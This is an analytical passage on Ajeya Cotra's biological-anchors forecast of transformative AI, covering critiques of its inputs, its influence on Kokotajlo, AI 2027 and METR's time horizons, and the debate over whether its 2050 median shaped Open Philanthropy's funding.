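Choosing between one childhood and the whole of animal evolution as the anchor shifts the date by 34 years at Cotra's growth rates and by 13 at Epoch's. Growth will probably slow, which would push the dates in the lower rows later, but if growth is fast enough, even a very poor estimate of the computation required gives a usable range of dates. Later forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo, could therefore keep Cotra's growth calculation and discard her biological anchors.

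The table is only a partial answer to Yudkowsky. It assumes that the true compute requirement lies between its top and bottom rows, and the only argument for treating the bottom row as a ceiling is that evolution needed no more than that. But nobody knows what kinds of program a developer would have to search through to copy evolution, or how to test them. The date implied by the lifetime anchor, in the top row, has passed without TAI, which counts against that anchor. The other anchors remain untested. Alexander couldn't decide whether Cotra's central estimate was skill or "just good luck".

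### Warnings about one or two inputs

Some critics accepted the general approach but said that a couple of numbers determined the result. The blogger Nostalgebraist called the report an elaborate wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law, the long fall in the price of computing, would continue. The model gave a 34% chance of transformative AI if algorithms improved but chips got no cheaper, against 78% with the full fall in prices. A defender replied that the model is meant to behave this way. It spreads the probability of transformative AI over about 20 orders of magnitude of computation, so every three orders of magnitude a developer gains should add roughly 3/20 to the probability.

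Nostalgebraist worried about the wrong input, Moore's law, since AI looks likely to arrive before it ends. But he also noted, almost as an aside, how little research supported Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. Alexander calls him "spiritually correct" for this.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a more specific criticism. Cotra had used probability distributions for the computation TAI requires but single fixed values for how fast chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, and Hobbhahn concluded that this made the model overconfident. With two more years of data than Cotra had, he also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed.

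Alexander thinks distributions for these rates might have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, which tests how far the answer moves when each input changes, and that this would have exposed the problem. That is doubtful unless the analysis also varied Cotra's limit on total algorithmic gains, because with the limit in place a faster rate hardly moves the date. Alexander's own experiment with the spreadsheet in 2022 made the forecast look robust. He changed the anchor weights, cut the maximum spending tenfold, slowed economic growth and chip progress, and sped up algorithmic progress to a halving every year and a half. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes "don't really do much". But several of the changes partly offset each other, and he never tried an algorithmic rate close to the one that researchers later measured.

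### Did the answer come first?

With this many adjustable inputs, a forecaster can unintentionally choose values that produce a respectable date. Yudkowsky hinted at this in 2021 when his fictional self asked which "tunable" parameters had produced exactly 30 years. He also thought that pages of alternative calculations would make the result seem more authoritative than it was. Karnofsky thought this gave a misleading picture of the foundation's conduct, since it had released the report only as a draft for comment.

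A commenter under Alexander's 2026 essay made the charge more carefully. The commenter suggested that "social pressures and vibes" might have more or less fixed Cotra's conclusion, so that a higher figure for algorithmic progress would have led her to adjust something else until the date looked reasonable again. The commenter accused her only of the motivated thinking most people do most of the time, not of deceit, and cited as evidence her 2022 revision, which moved in the same direction as opinion around her. Cotra had attributed most of that revision to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people" and little of it to events.

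Alexander replied that he had suspected the same thing but came to believe it less after looking into it. He said Cotra had only one study of algorithmic progress to work from, so she had little room to choose a different number, and even rounding its figure the other way would have left her forecast far too late. He slightly overstated this, since she also knew of Grace's study, but using that study would not have given her an earlier date.

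The commenter answered that Cotra had plenty of room to adjust other parts of the model. In her 2022 revision, she made about five changes that shortened her timelines, and none of them simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. For instance, she decided that automating AI research would be enough to transform the world, which lowered the bar for TAI. She could have reasoned that way in 2020. However, she also made changes that lengthened her timelines, including one based on a new finding that large models need more training data than she had thought, and she made the revision before the release of ChatGPT changed public opinion about AI.

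The commenter admitted that the charge is very hard to disprove. The exchange shows that judgements open to Cotra in 2020 could have moved her median by about a decade and that she made most of them in the direction of a later date, but it doesn't show why. Readers can see her make such a choice only in her adjustment to algorithmic progress, where she disclosed both the unadjusted figure and her reasons for assuming slower progress.

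## What later forecasters took from the report

Alexander credits Cotra with a clear way of thinking about AI progress and with terms the field now relies on, even though her date was wrong. If he is right, the report may have helped strategy through people who kept its method but reached earlier dates. The best-documented case is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate programming, and then AI research, by the end of 2027.

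Cotra wanted people to rework her numbers. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post announcing the report, she said she had focused on the structure and that the estimates were "very much in flux". She released the model as a Python program, and the post describes a link to the forecasting tool Elicit that let readers see other people's values for the same inputs.

### Kokotajlo's changes

Kokotajlo called the report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines. He compared it to a real climate model, and other forecasts to extending a graph of past temperatures. He liked how little it assumed. Someone who expected AI to run short of data rather than computing power could still use it by entering a high compute requirement and a rate at which data collection would improve. He thought everyone's timelines should be variations on Cotra's model.

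Kokotajlo spent a few months changing the settings in Cotra's spreadsheet one at a time, and found that their disagreement about the compute requirement affected the date most. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) asked how likely it is that TAI would have appeared by the end of 2020 if every computer had become a trillion times faster (12 orders of magnitude, or OOMs) in 2016. AlphaStar and GPT-3 each took about 1e23 FLOP to train, so their developers could have used 1e35 instead. The answer is therefore the probability that 1e35 FLOP is enough with 2020 methods. Cotra's median requirement was about 1e35, which makes her answer roughly 50%. Kokotajlo's was 90%, and he said it would have been 99% if he had ignored the chance that he was overlooking something.

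He defended that number by working out what 1e35 FLOP would buy:

- **A game player.** A brain-sized version of AlphaStar could train on all 30,000 games in an online store for about 1e34 FLOP.
- **A giant GPT.** A model with 1e17 parameters could learn from the world's text, audio and video for about the same amount. Developers could spend the rest on letting copies of it call on one another and breeding the best-performing teams.
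- **Artificial evolution.** Cotra had put evolution's computation at 1e41, so a simulated world would have to be a million times more efficient. He thought that might be possible, because designers could select directly for intelligence.
- **A rough brain simulation.** Running one for a simulated year costs about 1e25, which leaves enough for ten billion attempts.
- **Automated engineering.** Programs could test and improve designs for rockets or molecular machines in very detailed simulations.

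He thought each of the five projects would probably produce something transformative within five years. One reader expected the brain simulation to produce gibberish, because so many of its details were unspecified that finding the right ones would use up the budget. Asked why the other projects might fail too, the reader cited Cotra's arguments, including that human designs rarely beat evolution's, so both sides were using concepts from her report.

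| Input | Cotra | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 1e35 FLOP is enough with 2020 methods | about 50% | 90% |
| Price of computation | falls more slowly than under Moore's law | even odds that Moore's law continues |
| Algorithmic progress | requirement halves every two to three years | possibly faster |
| Event to forecast | TAI | the point at which AI makes it too late to change course |
| Median | about 2050 | about 2030 |

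The price of computation had little effect on Cotra's forecast. Even if Moore's law were certain to continue, her median would only move to about 2045. Kokotajlo used a simple calculation to show how much the compute requirement matters. Cotra put 50% of the probability below 1e35 FLOP, and her model reached a 30% chance of TAI a little after 2040. Those 30 points are 60% of the probability below 1e35. If the 50% is raised to 80% and the extra 30 points are spread in proportion to the existing probability, the chance by that date gains 18 points and becomes 48%. The median then comes about ten years earlier.

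The same arithmetic with Kokotajlo's own 90% still gives a date around 2040, so he must have changed more than that to reach 2030. On Cotra's assumptions about prices, budgets and algorithms, developers in 2030 could afford a model that would have taken about 1e29 FLOP to train with 2020 methods. If Kokotajlo had changed only the requirement, his median for it would have been about a million times lower than hers. He had a reason to consider a requirement near 1e29 FLOP, because he extrapolated from GPT-3 and thought a text model trained with that much computation would predict words better than people do. This evidence came from OpenAI's results with increasingly large language models, not from Cotra's report.

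He also suspected that the requirement would fall faster than Cotra projected. That is the input that later proved most wrong.

### Did he build on it, or only say so?

In the December 2025 thread *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter asked Yudkowsky whether he valued Kokotajlo's work, since Kokotajlo saw it as building directly on Cotra's. The commenter remembered a 2022 talk in which Kokotajlo argued for ten-year timelines and said he stood on Cotra's shoulders. Kokotajlo confirmed that he saw his work that way. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't imagine building anything sound on that foundation. He added that he probably would not have objected if Open Philanthropy had labelled the report obviously wrong but possibly useful to somebody later.

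Another commenter told Kokotajlo that his models were "obviously not building on Cotra's thing" and found the credit he gave her weird. The documents support Kokotajlo on his 2021 estimate. More than four years before this argument, he named her model, explained his disagreement as a different value for one of its inputs, and used her spreadsheet to calculate how many years it shifted the forecast. But he kept only her division of the problem into a compute requirement, falling prices, growing budgets and improving algorithms, and dropped the biological estimates, on which Cotra had spent most of her effort.

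Kokotajlo recalled in the thread that he had gone through the spreadsheet, changed each input to what seemed more correct to him and got a median of "something like" 2030. A commenter asked why not admit that the forecaster starts with an intuition and then looks for numbers to fit it, if the same method could equally well produce 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that he thought playing with the model had shifted his intuitions and not the reverse, though he found it hard to be sure. He agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and said he used models to state, refine and sometimes change his own.

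The objection is right that his main input, the 90%, was his reaction to imagining the five projects. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* describes itself as more subjective and "hand-wavy" than a list of technical corrections would have been. But he still learned from the model that an argument about chip prices could shift the forecast by at most five years, while one about the compute requirement could shift it by ten or more. His critics could also see exactly which number to attack.

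Better evidence that models change Kokotajlo's mind comes from a later model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave a later date for the full automation of coding than he expected. His gut feeling was that it could not be more than five years away, but he decided his intuitions were probably wrong and mostly went with the model, which lengthened his timelines.

The same update also gives the sceptics some support. The project's median date for automated coding moved three to five years later than in its previous model. The project attributes this mainly to changes in how it modelled the automation of AI research, and less to new evidence about AI. A date that moves that far when the modelling changes still depends heavily on the modeller's judgement.

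### What AI 2027 owes to the report

The scenario's computing figures and its date came from separate calculations, and neither needed Cotra's anchors.

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100s in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027. That is about 2.25 times a year, with a factor of 1.35 from better chips and 1.65 from making more of them. He expected the leading company's share to rise by about half each year, so its computing power would grow roughly 3.4 times a year. The largest training runs would then grow from about 1e27 FLOP in early 2025 to 2e28 by early 2027. AI 2027 took its prediction of models trained with a thousand times more compute than GPT-4 from this forecast.

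Dean and Cotra both forecast how much computation a developer can get. Cotra extended long-run trends in prices and spending, while Dean used Epoch AI's data on chips, the production plans of the manufacturers TSMC and SK Hynix, and reports of what AI companies were spending.

*Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* estimated when AI could replace a company's best programmers by extending a trend from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models on tasks of different lengths. The estimate depended on a judgment about how long a task AI would have to be able to complete. According to AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, one expert's range for this ran from 16 to 4,000 hours of human work, and the upper end of Eli Lifland's was 1,200 years, because he was unsure how well METR's tests reflected real jobs.

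This resembles Cotra's calculation, with a very uncertain threshold and a measured rate of progress towards it. But anyone extending a trend to a threshold would produce something similar, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence of influence. Kokotajlo says the project's inspiration was *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about the coming years that he posted in 2021 and describes as "basically entirely intuition-based". At most, Cotra's report helped persuade one of the scenario's main authors that AI might come soon, and the evidence for that is his own account.

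The December 2025 model draws more on Cotra's work. Its developers trace forecasts that compare computers with the brain from Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg to Cotra and then to Davidson's model. They credit Cotra with estimating the computation needed to train a brain-like system and converting better algorithms into an equivalent amount of computation. Their model also follows the growth of training compute, but it estimates how much is needed by extrapolating METR's results, which they consider better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

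Compute-based forecasting was decades old when Cotra wrote her report, which also limits the credit she is due. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks such forecasts have a surprisingly good record and singles out the early ones. Cotra reasoned more carefully by considering the cost of training, but most forecasters' current dates are closer to Kurzweil's and Legg's than to hers.

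Still, people did use her version as common ground. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 written dialogue, Cotra and Kokotajlo argued with Ege Erdil, whose timelines were much longer. The introduction says that Cotra and Kokotajlo both used a compute-centred model, and gives her report and Davidson's as examples. The researcher who defended Open Philanthropy in Yudkowsky's thread said that the "bio anchors lineage" and METR's measurements influenced his own timelines most. He considered the approach a bad way to predict timelines, but better than all the others.

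### Time horizons

Alexander says the report introduced the idea of "time horizons". That term is now the usual name for METR's measurements, but Cotra and METR use "horizon" to mean different things.

Cotra's "effective horizon length" is the wait for feedback during training, which affects how much computation the training takes. METR's time horizon measures a finished model's ability by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, where length is how long a task takes a skilled person.

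Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, measured it on 170 tasks, ranging from one-second questions to software projects that take 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them, over 800 attempts and 2,529 hours in all. They then ran each model on the tasks and fitted the curve

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h the probability is one half. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes in 2025. The horizon had doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) later gave Claude Opus 4.5 about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a plausible range from under two hours to over 20, and warned that this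 is not how long an AI can work by itself.

Kwa and colleagues cite Cotra, but they credit Richard Ngo's 2023 essay with the idea of describing AI by the length of the tasks it can do, measured in human time. They say that Cotra and Carlsmith had discussed "similar concepts". In a forum post about the same work, METR also names Ngo first and lists Cotra's report as earlier work on the idea. Cotra commented on a draft of the paper. AI Futures Project calls her report the first discussion of horizons it knows of, but says the definition in use derives more directly from Ngo's.

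Cotra had a related idea first, and METR acknowledges it, but none of these documents shows that her idea led to the measurements. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) called extrapolating horizons at a chosen success rate "novel and interesting".

Cotra's concept of horizon length helps explain METR's. Companies train models mainly on tasks with quick feedback, such as predicting the next word, because a model can practise those billions of times. It can't practise founding a company that often. The AI Futures Project uses this difference to explain why AI systems find long tasks so much harder than short ones, even though people who can write a short program can usually write a long one.

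Cotra's short-horizon anchor concerns models trained with feedback within seconds, and such a model might go on to do tasks lasting days. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander mistakenly treats the anchor as a claim about the length of tasks a model can do. He argues that METR's results rule it out, since models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and TAI has not arrived. At the growth rates Epoch AI has measured, developers will reach the anchor's compute requirement only around 2027, so it could still turn out to be right.

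### Computing data and the billion-dollar training run

The systematic collection of data on training compute, now Epoch AI's best-known work, began before the 2020 report, though people have also credited the report with prompting it. According to Kwa and colleagues, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez reported in 2018 that the computation in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Epoch AI later added newer models and data on training text and energy.

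Cotra's project grew out of discussions with two advisers, one of whom was Amodei, and she took her rate of algorithmic progress from a study Hernandez co-wrote. So on this subject, the influence we can trace is that of OpenAI's researchers on Cotra. Epoch AI's staff certainly studied her report, since they published a guide to it, and Marius Hobbhahn, who criticised its fixed growth rates, co-wrote a 2022 paper on compute trends with Epoch's Jaime Sevilla. It is therefore plausible that the report encouraged their work, but this doesn't show that they needed the report to do it.

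"Effective compute" also has several sources. Cotra helped make it the standard way to combine hardware and algorithms in a forecast. But Hernandez and Brown had already expressed algorithmic improvements as savings in computation, and Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* takes its definition of the term from Epoch researchers.

Alexander's claim that Cotra "nailed the scaling hypothesis" needs the same qualification. OpenAI researchers published their scaling laws for language models in January 2020 and GPT-3 that May, while Cotra was still writing. Anyone who followed that work could have concluded that more computation would keep producing better models, and Cotra added estimates of cost and timing.

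Cotra's most successful prediction was that a training run would cost a billion dollars by 2025. Dean estimates that GPT-4, trained in 2022, cost around $100 million to train, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5. He thinks OpenAI's largest run in 2024 used 100,000 H100s for four months. He estimates that the company rented an average of 250,000 such chips that year for about $5.4 billion, which would put the cost of the run at about $720 million.

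These are all outsiders' estimates. If they are right, and nobody made a much larger run in 2025, Cotra's figure was too high by a factor of 1.4 to 2.5. That is a small error for a forecast made when the largest runs cost a few million dollars. Her forecast was also far closer than that of superforecasters, who predicted in 2022 that the figure for 2024 would be $35 million.

Cotra forecast the amount of computation even more accurately. Her price assumptions implied that a dollar would buy about 4e17 FLOP in 2025, so a billion-dollar run would use 4e26 FLOP. Dean's estimate for the 2024 run is 3e26. Cotra based her figure on prices and budgets, without using any of the biological anchors.

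## Whether the 2050 date steered funding

Anyone with the spreadsheet could keep Cotra's method and change her date, as Kokotajlo did. But an organisation that needed Open Philanthropy's money had less freedom to act on a different date if the foundation's staff believed hers. Yudkowsky thinks they did, and that their belief determined which AI safety work they funded.

He made the charge on 20 December 2025 in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, which he posted on LessWrong and on the forum of the effective altruism (EA) movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good. He had been making the charge in private and felt guilty that the people he criticised had had no chance to answer. He asked insiders to show him where he was wrong.

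### What Yudkowsky alleged

In Yudkowsky's account, Open Philanthropy and the wider EA movement, especially in Oxford, were wrong about how soon AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in catastrophe. He wrote that these views were "in control of funding" and that the foundation promoted them at the expense of better ones. On timing, he pointed to Cotra's median and recalled that leaders who disagreed with it mostly expected AI even later. On catastrophe, he pointed to Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which estimated the risk at about 5%. Carlsmith had split the route to catastrophe into stages and multiplied their probabilities, a method Yudkowsky considers a fallacy.

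As his most direct evidence, he recalls foundation staff telling him in person that the two reports were representative of the foundation's view, that it would base decisions about MIRI's funding on roughly those premises, and that MIRI should try to address them. He did not name the staff or say when the conversation took place.

Yudkowsky also supposes that a funder's staff drift towards whatever opinions draw the least contempt, and that applicants learn those opinions and write to suit them. He therefore rules out much of the evidence a defender might offer, such as internal debate, talks by invited dissenters or forum posts by mid-level employees. He rules out public statements that conceded a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 too, because he thinks such mild warnings did harm.

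He said he would change his mind if, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people who expected AI sooner or thought catastrophe more likely had controlled substantial money, or the foundation had put its reputation behind their views. After that, he explained in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, people could expect AI soon without losing respect, so later opinions are weak evidence of how the foundation had formed its earlier ones.

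This test concerns what people believed, but several of the replies pointed out that a grantmaker who thinks AI is probably 30 years away can still spend most of her budget on the possibility that it is 10 years away.

### Grants for an early arrival

Rohin Shah, now a safety researcher at DeepMind, earned his doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which Open Philanthropy funded. He agreed with Yudkowsky's description of the foundation's beliefs around 2020, saying a fair one-line summary would have been a median timeline of about 30 years and about a 10% chance of ruin. But he thought these beliefs had made little difference to its grants for technical research. People almost always want to act on shorter timelines and higher risks than that, he said, because they have more influence if AI turns out that way.

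Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, went further in the same thread. His impression was that most of the foundation's AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky's figures. He thought the programme would have looked completely different if staff had done whatever was best on the assumption that AI was more than 30 years off and the risk below 10%. He admitted that he had given evidence for only some of this.

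The evidence he did give is a 2016 document in which Karnofsky explained why the foundation was going to make AI a priority. Karnofsky wrote that he would probably have kept AI as a focus area even without his estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, but that "holding this view is important to prioritize the cause as highly" as he planned to. This is better evidence than anyone's memory, because Karnofsky was in charge of the programme and wrote it four years before Cotra's draft and nine years before this argument. Alexander Berger, now the foundation's chief executive, called the estimate "very prescient in hindsight" in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025).

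The 2016 statement also limits how much harm Cotra's report could have done. Karnofsky had justified the foundation's work by a chance of at least 10% that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, and Cotra put that chance at 18%. A grantmaker who followed his reasoning therefore had no cause to relax, though someone who remembered only "2050" might have.

Still, Shah's argument does not make the date irrelevant. Suppose a dollar does four times as much good if AI arrives by 2036 as it does if AI arrives later. If p is the probability of the early arrival, the share of the expected good that comes from the early case is

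share = 4p ÷ (4p + 1 − p)

| Probability of arrival by 2036 | Share of the expected good |
|---|---|
| 10% (Karnofsky's minimum in 2016) | 31% |
| 18% (Cotra in 2020) | 47% |
| 50% (about what Kokotajlo's forecast implied, or less) | 80% |

The factor of four is invented, but any moderate factor gives the same pattern. A funder who reasons as Shah describes will give early arrival much more attention than its probability alone would justify, and still more if that probability rises. The foundation could therefore have prepared for early AI but, because of Cotra's figure, done less than a better forecast would have justified.

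Cotra (2021), in *AMA*, wrote that the gap between medians of 2050 and 2032 "would make a difference to Open Phil's prioritization". She was answering Kokotajlo, who had suggested on the EA Forum that moving everyone's median to the earlier date might change little, because people choose their work mostly for other reasons. Cotra added that the foundation was trying to do projects that could convince it of much shorter timelines than hers.

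That answer supports both sides. Staff were looking for evidence against the report within months of its release, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the foundation had settled on a comfortable opinion. But one of them also thought the foundation would behave differently if its median were 2032.

In the same session, somebody asked why the foundation did not fund more people and projects in AI safety. Cotra, who did research rather than grantmaking, could only speculate that evaluating an early-career applicant took a lot of work for a small grant, so grantmakers preferred larger ones, for instance to a new professor who would mentor students. She said such grants could produce exponential growth in the number of people working on the problem. That plan takes years to work, so it makes more sense if transformative AI arrives late. But she attributed the preference to limited staff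 time and did not mention the date.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky oversaw the foundation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, so the charge is largely about him. He replied that a 10% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 had been plenty to motivate urgent action, and had felt like a bold bet compared with what most people implicitly believed. He said he had spent significant time during those years on what the foundation should do if it had ten, five or three years left, and on whether it was already doing those things.

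He also argued that a bad forecast does not necessarily lead to a bad decision. A stock trader, he said, puts much more work into deciding whether to buy or sell and how to hedge than into estimating the full range of prices the stock might reach. Similarly, a funder can choose grants that do well across many possible dates, and someone with an excellent forecast can still choose badly.

He thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have been worse. Many of them wanted the foundation to spend heavily on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to work less on policy. Another common attitude was that the foundation should give away as much money as possible and fund anything that could plausibly absorb it. He said he did not wish there had been more of that, even if AGI were now only a year away.

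The distinction between forecasts and decisions is sound, but it is an awkward defence of this forecast, because the foundation wanted it to help decide how much to give to AI relative to its other causes. A trader who would have bought more shares if a price forecast had been higher can't say that the forecast didn't matter. Karnofsky's account of planning for three, five and ten years would be more persuasive if he had named any resulting grants in the thread.

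His point about policy is stronger, since he is glad to have kept something that many people with the shortest timelines wanted less of. It also shows that short timelines did not imply a single spending programme. If Cotra's date had been 2035, the foundation's staff would still have had to choose between laboratories, universities and governments, and the date would not have settled that choice.

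Shah had called Cotra's biological comparison kind of crazy in some absolute sense, though better than the alternatives. Another commenter asked Shah whether it wasn't a mistake for a funder to invest heavily in the best of several bad arguments. The commenter argued that a crazy argument for a given year should hardly change anyone's mind, because people can produce crazy arguments for any year.

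Shah replied that doing nothing is also a choice. He thought it would have been a mistake to adopt Cotra's probabilities unchanged, or to do things that would be very harmful if a slightly different possibility turned out to be true. Otherwise, he thought a funder should look for grants that don't depend on the date and, if that would give up too much value, use the best information available. He considered this one of the foundation's great strengths between 2016 and 2020, when it put serious effort into the chance that AGI was less than two decades away even though nearly everybody thought it was far off and the arguments had little connection to reality.

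### Did applicants write what the funder wanted?

Yudkowsky did not dispute the 2016 statement. He told Shlegeris that the foundation's value depended on what would have happened without it, and that its money had tended to produce papers that did more harm than good. He thought that if staff told researchers that AI was probably many years away and wouldn't kill everyone, but that they would like some papers just in case, the staff would get bad papers. Shlegeris asked whether this meant the claims he had just defended didn't matter to Yudkowsky's argument after all.

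The question was fair, because Yudkowsky had first asked whether dissenters had power over the money and was now arguing about the quality of the work it bought. The second complaint could be true even if every grant had assumed AI by 2030. He attributed the bad papers to a mixture of selection and researchers "knowing implicitly where their bread is buttered".

As an example, he wrote that a funder can hire superforecasters and get back a 1% probability that AI will win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which AI systems then did. In the replies, one commenter who had checked the report of the 2022 tournament said the superforecasters had given at least 5%. Another pointed out that the superforecasters expected much slower progress than the foundation's own staff did, for instance in spending on training runs. Forecasters trying to please Open Philanthropy would have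 erred toward predicting faster progress.

Open Philanthropy stated in 2023 that it gave no funding specifically for the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It did recommend $6.3 million for the organisers' future research in December 2022, so a sceptic might suspect that they had hoped for such funding. But Jacob Steinhardt, an adviser to the foundation, said it had paid for a separate set of forecasts he commissioned, and those underestimated progress too. So did some AI-focused forecasters he had worked with as a check. The most likely explanation is that nearly everyone underestimated AI in the early 2020s.

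Yudkowsky replied that an institution can want the kind of disagreement that makes its own views look daring, and that forecasters may sense this. He conceded that he should move somewhat towards the view that superforecasters were simply worse at forecasting AI than he had thought. His remaining theory is hard to test because it predicts that people will either agree with the funder or disagree in the direction the funder secretly prefers.

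Shah recalled a more directly relevant exchange from his time at the Berkeley centre. He and his colleagues asked someone from Open Philanthropy for an opinion, and the person declined to give one because the foundation did not want its grantees to adjust their views to match its own. Shah found this frustrating and argued about it. He acknowledged that researchers might have conformed anyway. He thought people deferred to the foundation less because of its money than because its staff had a reputation as good thinkers, much as others defer to Yudkowsky.

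This is nearly the reverse of what Yudkowsky remembers staff telling MIRI. Both memories may be accurate. One official might not have mentioned the foundation's views to academics they trusted, so as not to influence them, while another might have spelled out those views to explain to a more controversial applicant why its chances were poor. If so, the pressure to argue from the foundation's premises fell mainly on the applicants who disagreed with it most.

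MIRI's case has another explanation, though. A commenter recalled that the foundation, in its write-up of a grant to MIRI, gave $0.5 million to $1.5 million as a reasonable range and said it had chosen the bottom because of the signal that would send. The commenter had also heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that the foundation feared for its own credibility. This supports Yudkowsky's view that the funder worried about how it looked. But if the foundation held back because of MIRI's reputation among academics, an earlier date in Cotra's report would not have brought MIRI more money.

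### Views the foundation made public

Yudkowsky has a better case on publicity, the other half of his test. Shah recalled three reports from the foundation that implied different timelines. Cotra's had a median about 30 years away. Davidson's work on "semi-informative priors", which estimates AI's arrival from the history of other research goals, gave much longer timelines. Davidson's later model, in which AI speeds up its own development, gave much shorter ones, but it came out two months after ChatGPT.

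Shah did not believe that the foundation had held the last report back until short timelines became respectable. He argued that this would have required a large and supposedly broken organisation to notice the change of mood, revise its strategy, tell its staff, polish the report and clear it for release within two months. Someone who had worked on the model's engineering confirmed that the report was essentially finished well before ChatGPT. This rules out the suspected motive, and it means the foundation was paying for work on short timelines throughout 2022, which is some of what Yudkowsky had asked to see.

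Before ChatGPT, the published forecasts available to outsiders were Cotra's, Davidson's even longer one, and Karnofsky's popular articles, which recommended Cotra's. But according to one commenter, some people close to the foundation held shorter timelines and kept them quiet. The commenter had attended a confidential talk in 2018 where two people whom the foundation treated as senior advisers on AI said they wanted to take short timelines seriously. The two demanded secrecy because they feared that others would hear only that AI was important and would rush to build it. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill also remembered, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, that people around the foundation generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast.

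If these memories are right, Shlegeris accurately describes what many insiders believed, and Yudkowsky what the public heard. There was a respectable reason for the secrecy, but because of it Cotra's median was the foundation's best-known estimate.

The record on catastrophe is less favourable to Yudkowsky. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Karnofsky wrote publicly that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. He confirmed in 2025 that this had been his view for most of the period in question. So the person who ran the programme had openly rejected the position Yudkowsky attributed to the foundation. Yudkowsky answered that the statement did not help anyone trying to raise the alarm and that "takeover" might include good outcomes. Another commenter thought Karnofsky clearly meant a disaster.

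Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the EA movement, was less critical of the reports. He thought Yudkowsky overstated the difference in beliefs but had its direction right. He saw the reports as earnest attempts to work things out in public, and thought the authors' jobs at a big funder confused matters only a little. Yudkowsky agreed that they were earnest, but said that it is very hard to keep funders and friends from influencing one's beliefs about AI and that the foundation never treated this as a hard problem. He blamed the people who commissioned and cited Cotra's work more than he blamed her.

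### The 2023 contest

In March 2023, Open Philanthropy launched a contest for essays that could affect its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It received 135 entries and awarded six prizes totalling $225,000. Outside the contest, it gave $75,000 to the organisers of the superforecasters' tournament, whose results it called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

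Yudkowsky says that all the prize money went to people who argued for longer timelines and lower risk, and that anybody who understood the foundation could have predicted this. His description of the winners is right. One argued from interest rates that financial markets did not expect AGI soon, and another argued that the usual way of combining estimates makes the risk look too high. When a reader asked whether the foundation had become less worried, one of the organisers replied that the winners were "more skeptical of AI risks than we are" and had not changed the judges' views much. The organiser did not find this surprising, because the contest had sought the best challenges to the foundation's beliefs.

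That explains only part of it. A challenge can argue for shorter or longer timelines. Marius Hobbhahn's critique of Cotra's report argued for shorter ones, as its title made clear, and won no prize. The judges could have rewarded his correction to her rate of algorithmic progress, which turned out to be her largest error. The foundation gave a separate prize to a tournament whose forecast for the cost of the largest training run in 2024 was already below Dean's estimate for GPT-4, which was trained in 2022.

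The judges' own probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, so even the judge with the shortest timelines thought AGI was probably more than 20 years away. Cotra, who wrote the report, had by then moved her median to 2040 for transformative AI, which by her definition is a more demanding milestone than AGI. Months after ChatGPT, the people the foundation chose to judge its worldview still expected AI later than she did.

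By Yudkowsky's own rule, events after November 2022 are not evidence about how the foundation used to think, but if it still leaned towards later dates after ChatGPT, it presumably did so before. The contest's prizes were very small compared with the grants budget. A commenter believed that the foundation ran the contest only because the bankrupt donor FTX had started it, and was not excited by the entries. The foundation warned that different judges might reasonably have picked different winners. By one reader's count, only one of the six winning essays was about timing, so the contest is better evidence of the foundation's attitude to risk than of its views on the date.

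### How fast the money went out

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger acknowledges the "slow start" of the foundation's work on technical AI safety. Its spending on that work rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that commitments to a broader set of grants, which includes security and training people for the field, rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. The foundation expected these commitments to pass $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone.

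The head of that work gives earlier expected dates as the first reason for the increase and writes that people who took short timelines seriously look "increasingly correct". This is the best documentary evidence for one part of Yudkowsky's charge. Shah and Shlegeris discussed which scenarios the grants were for, but did not really answer that part. The foundation's recent behaviour suggests that its beliefs about the date also affect how much it spends and how quickly.

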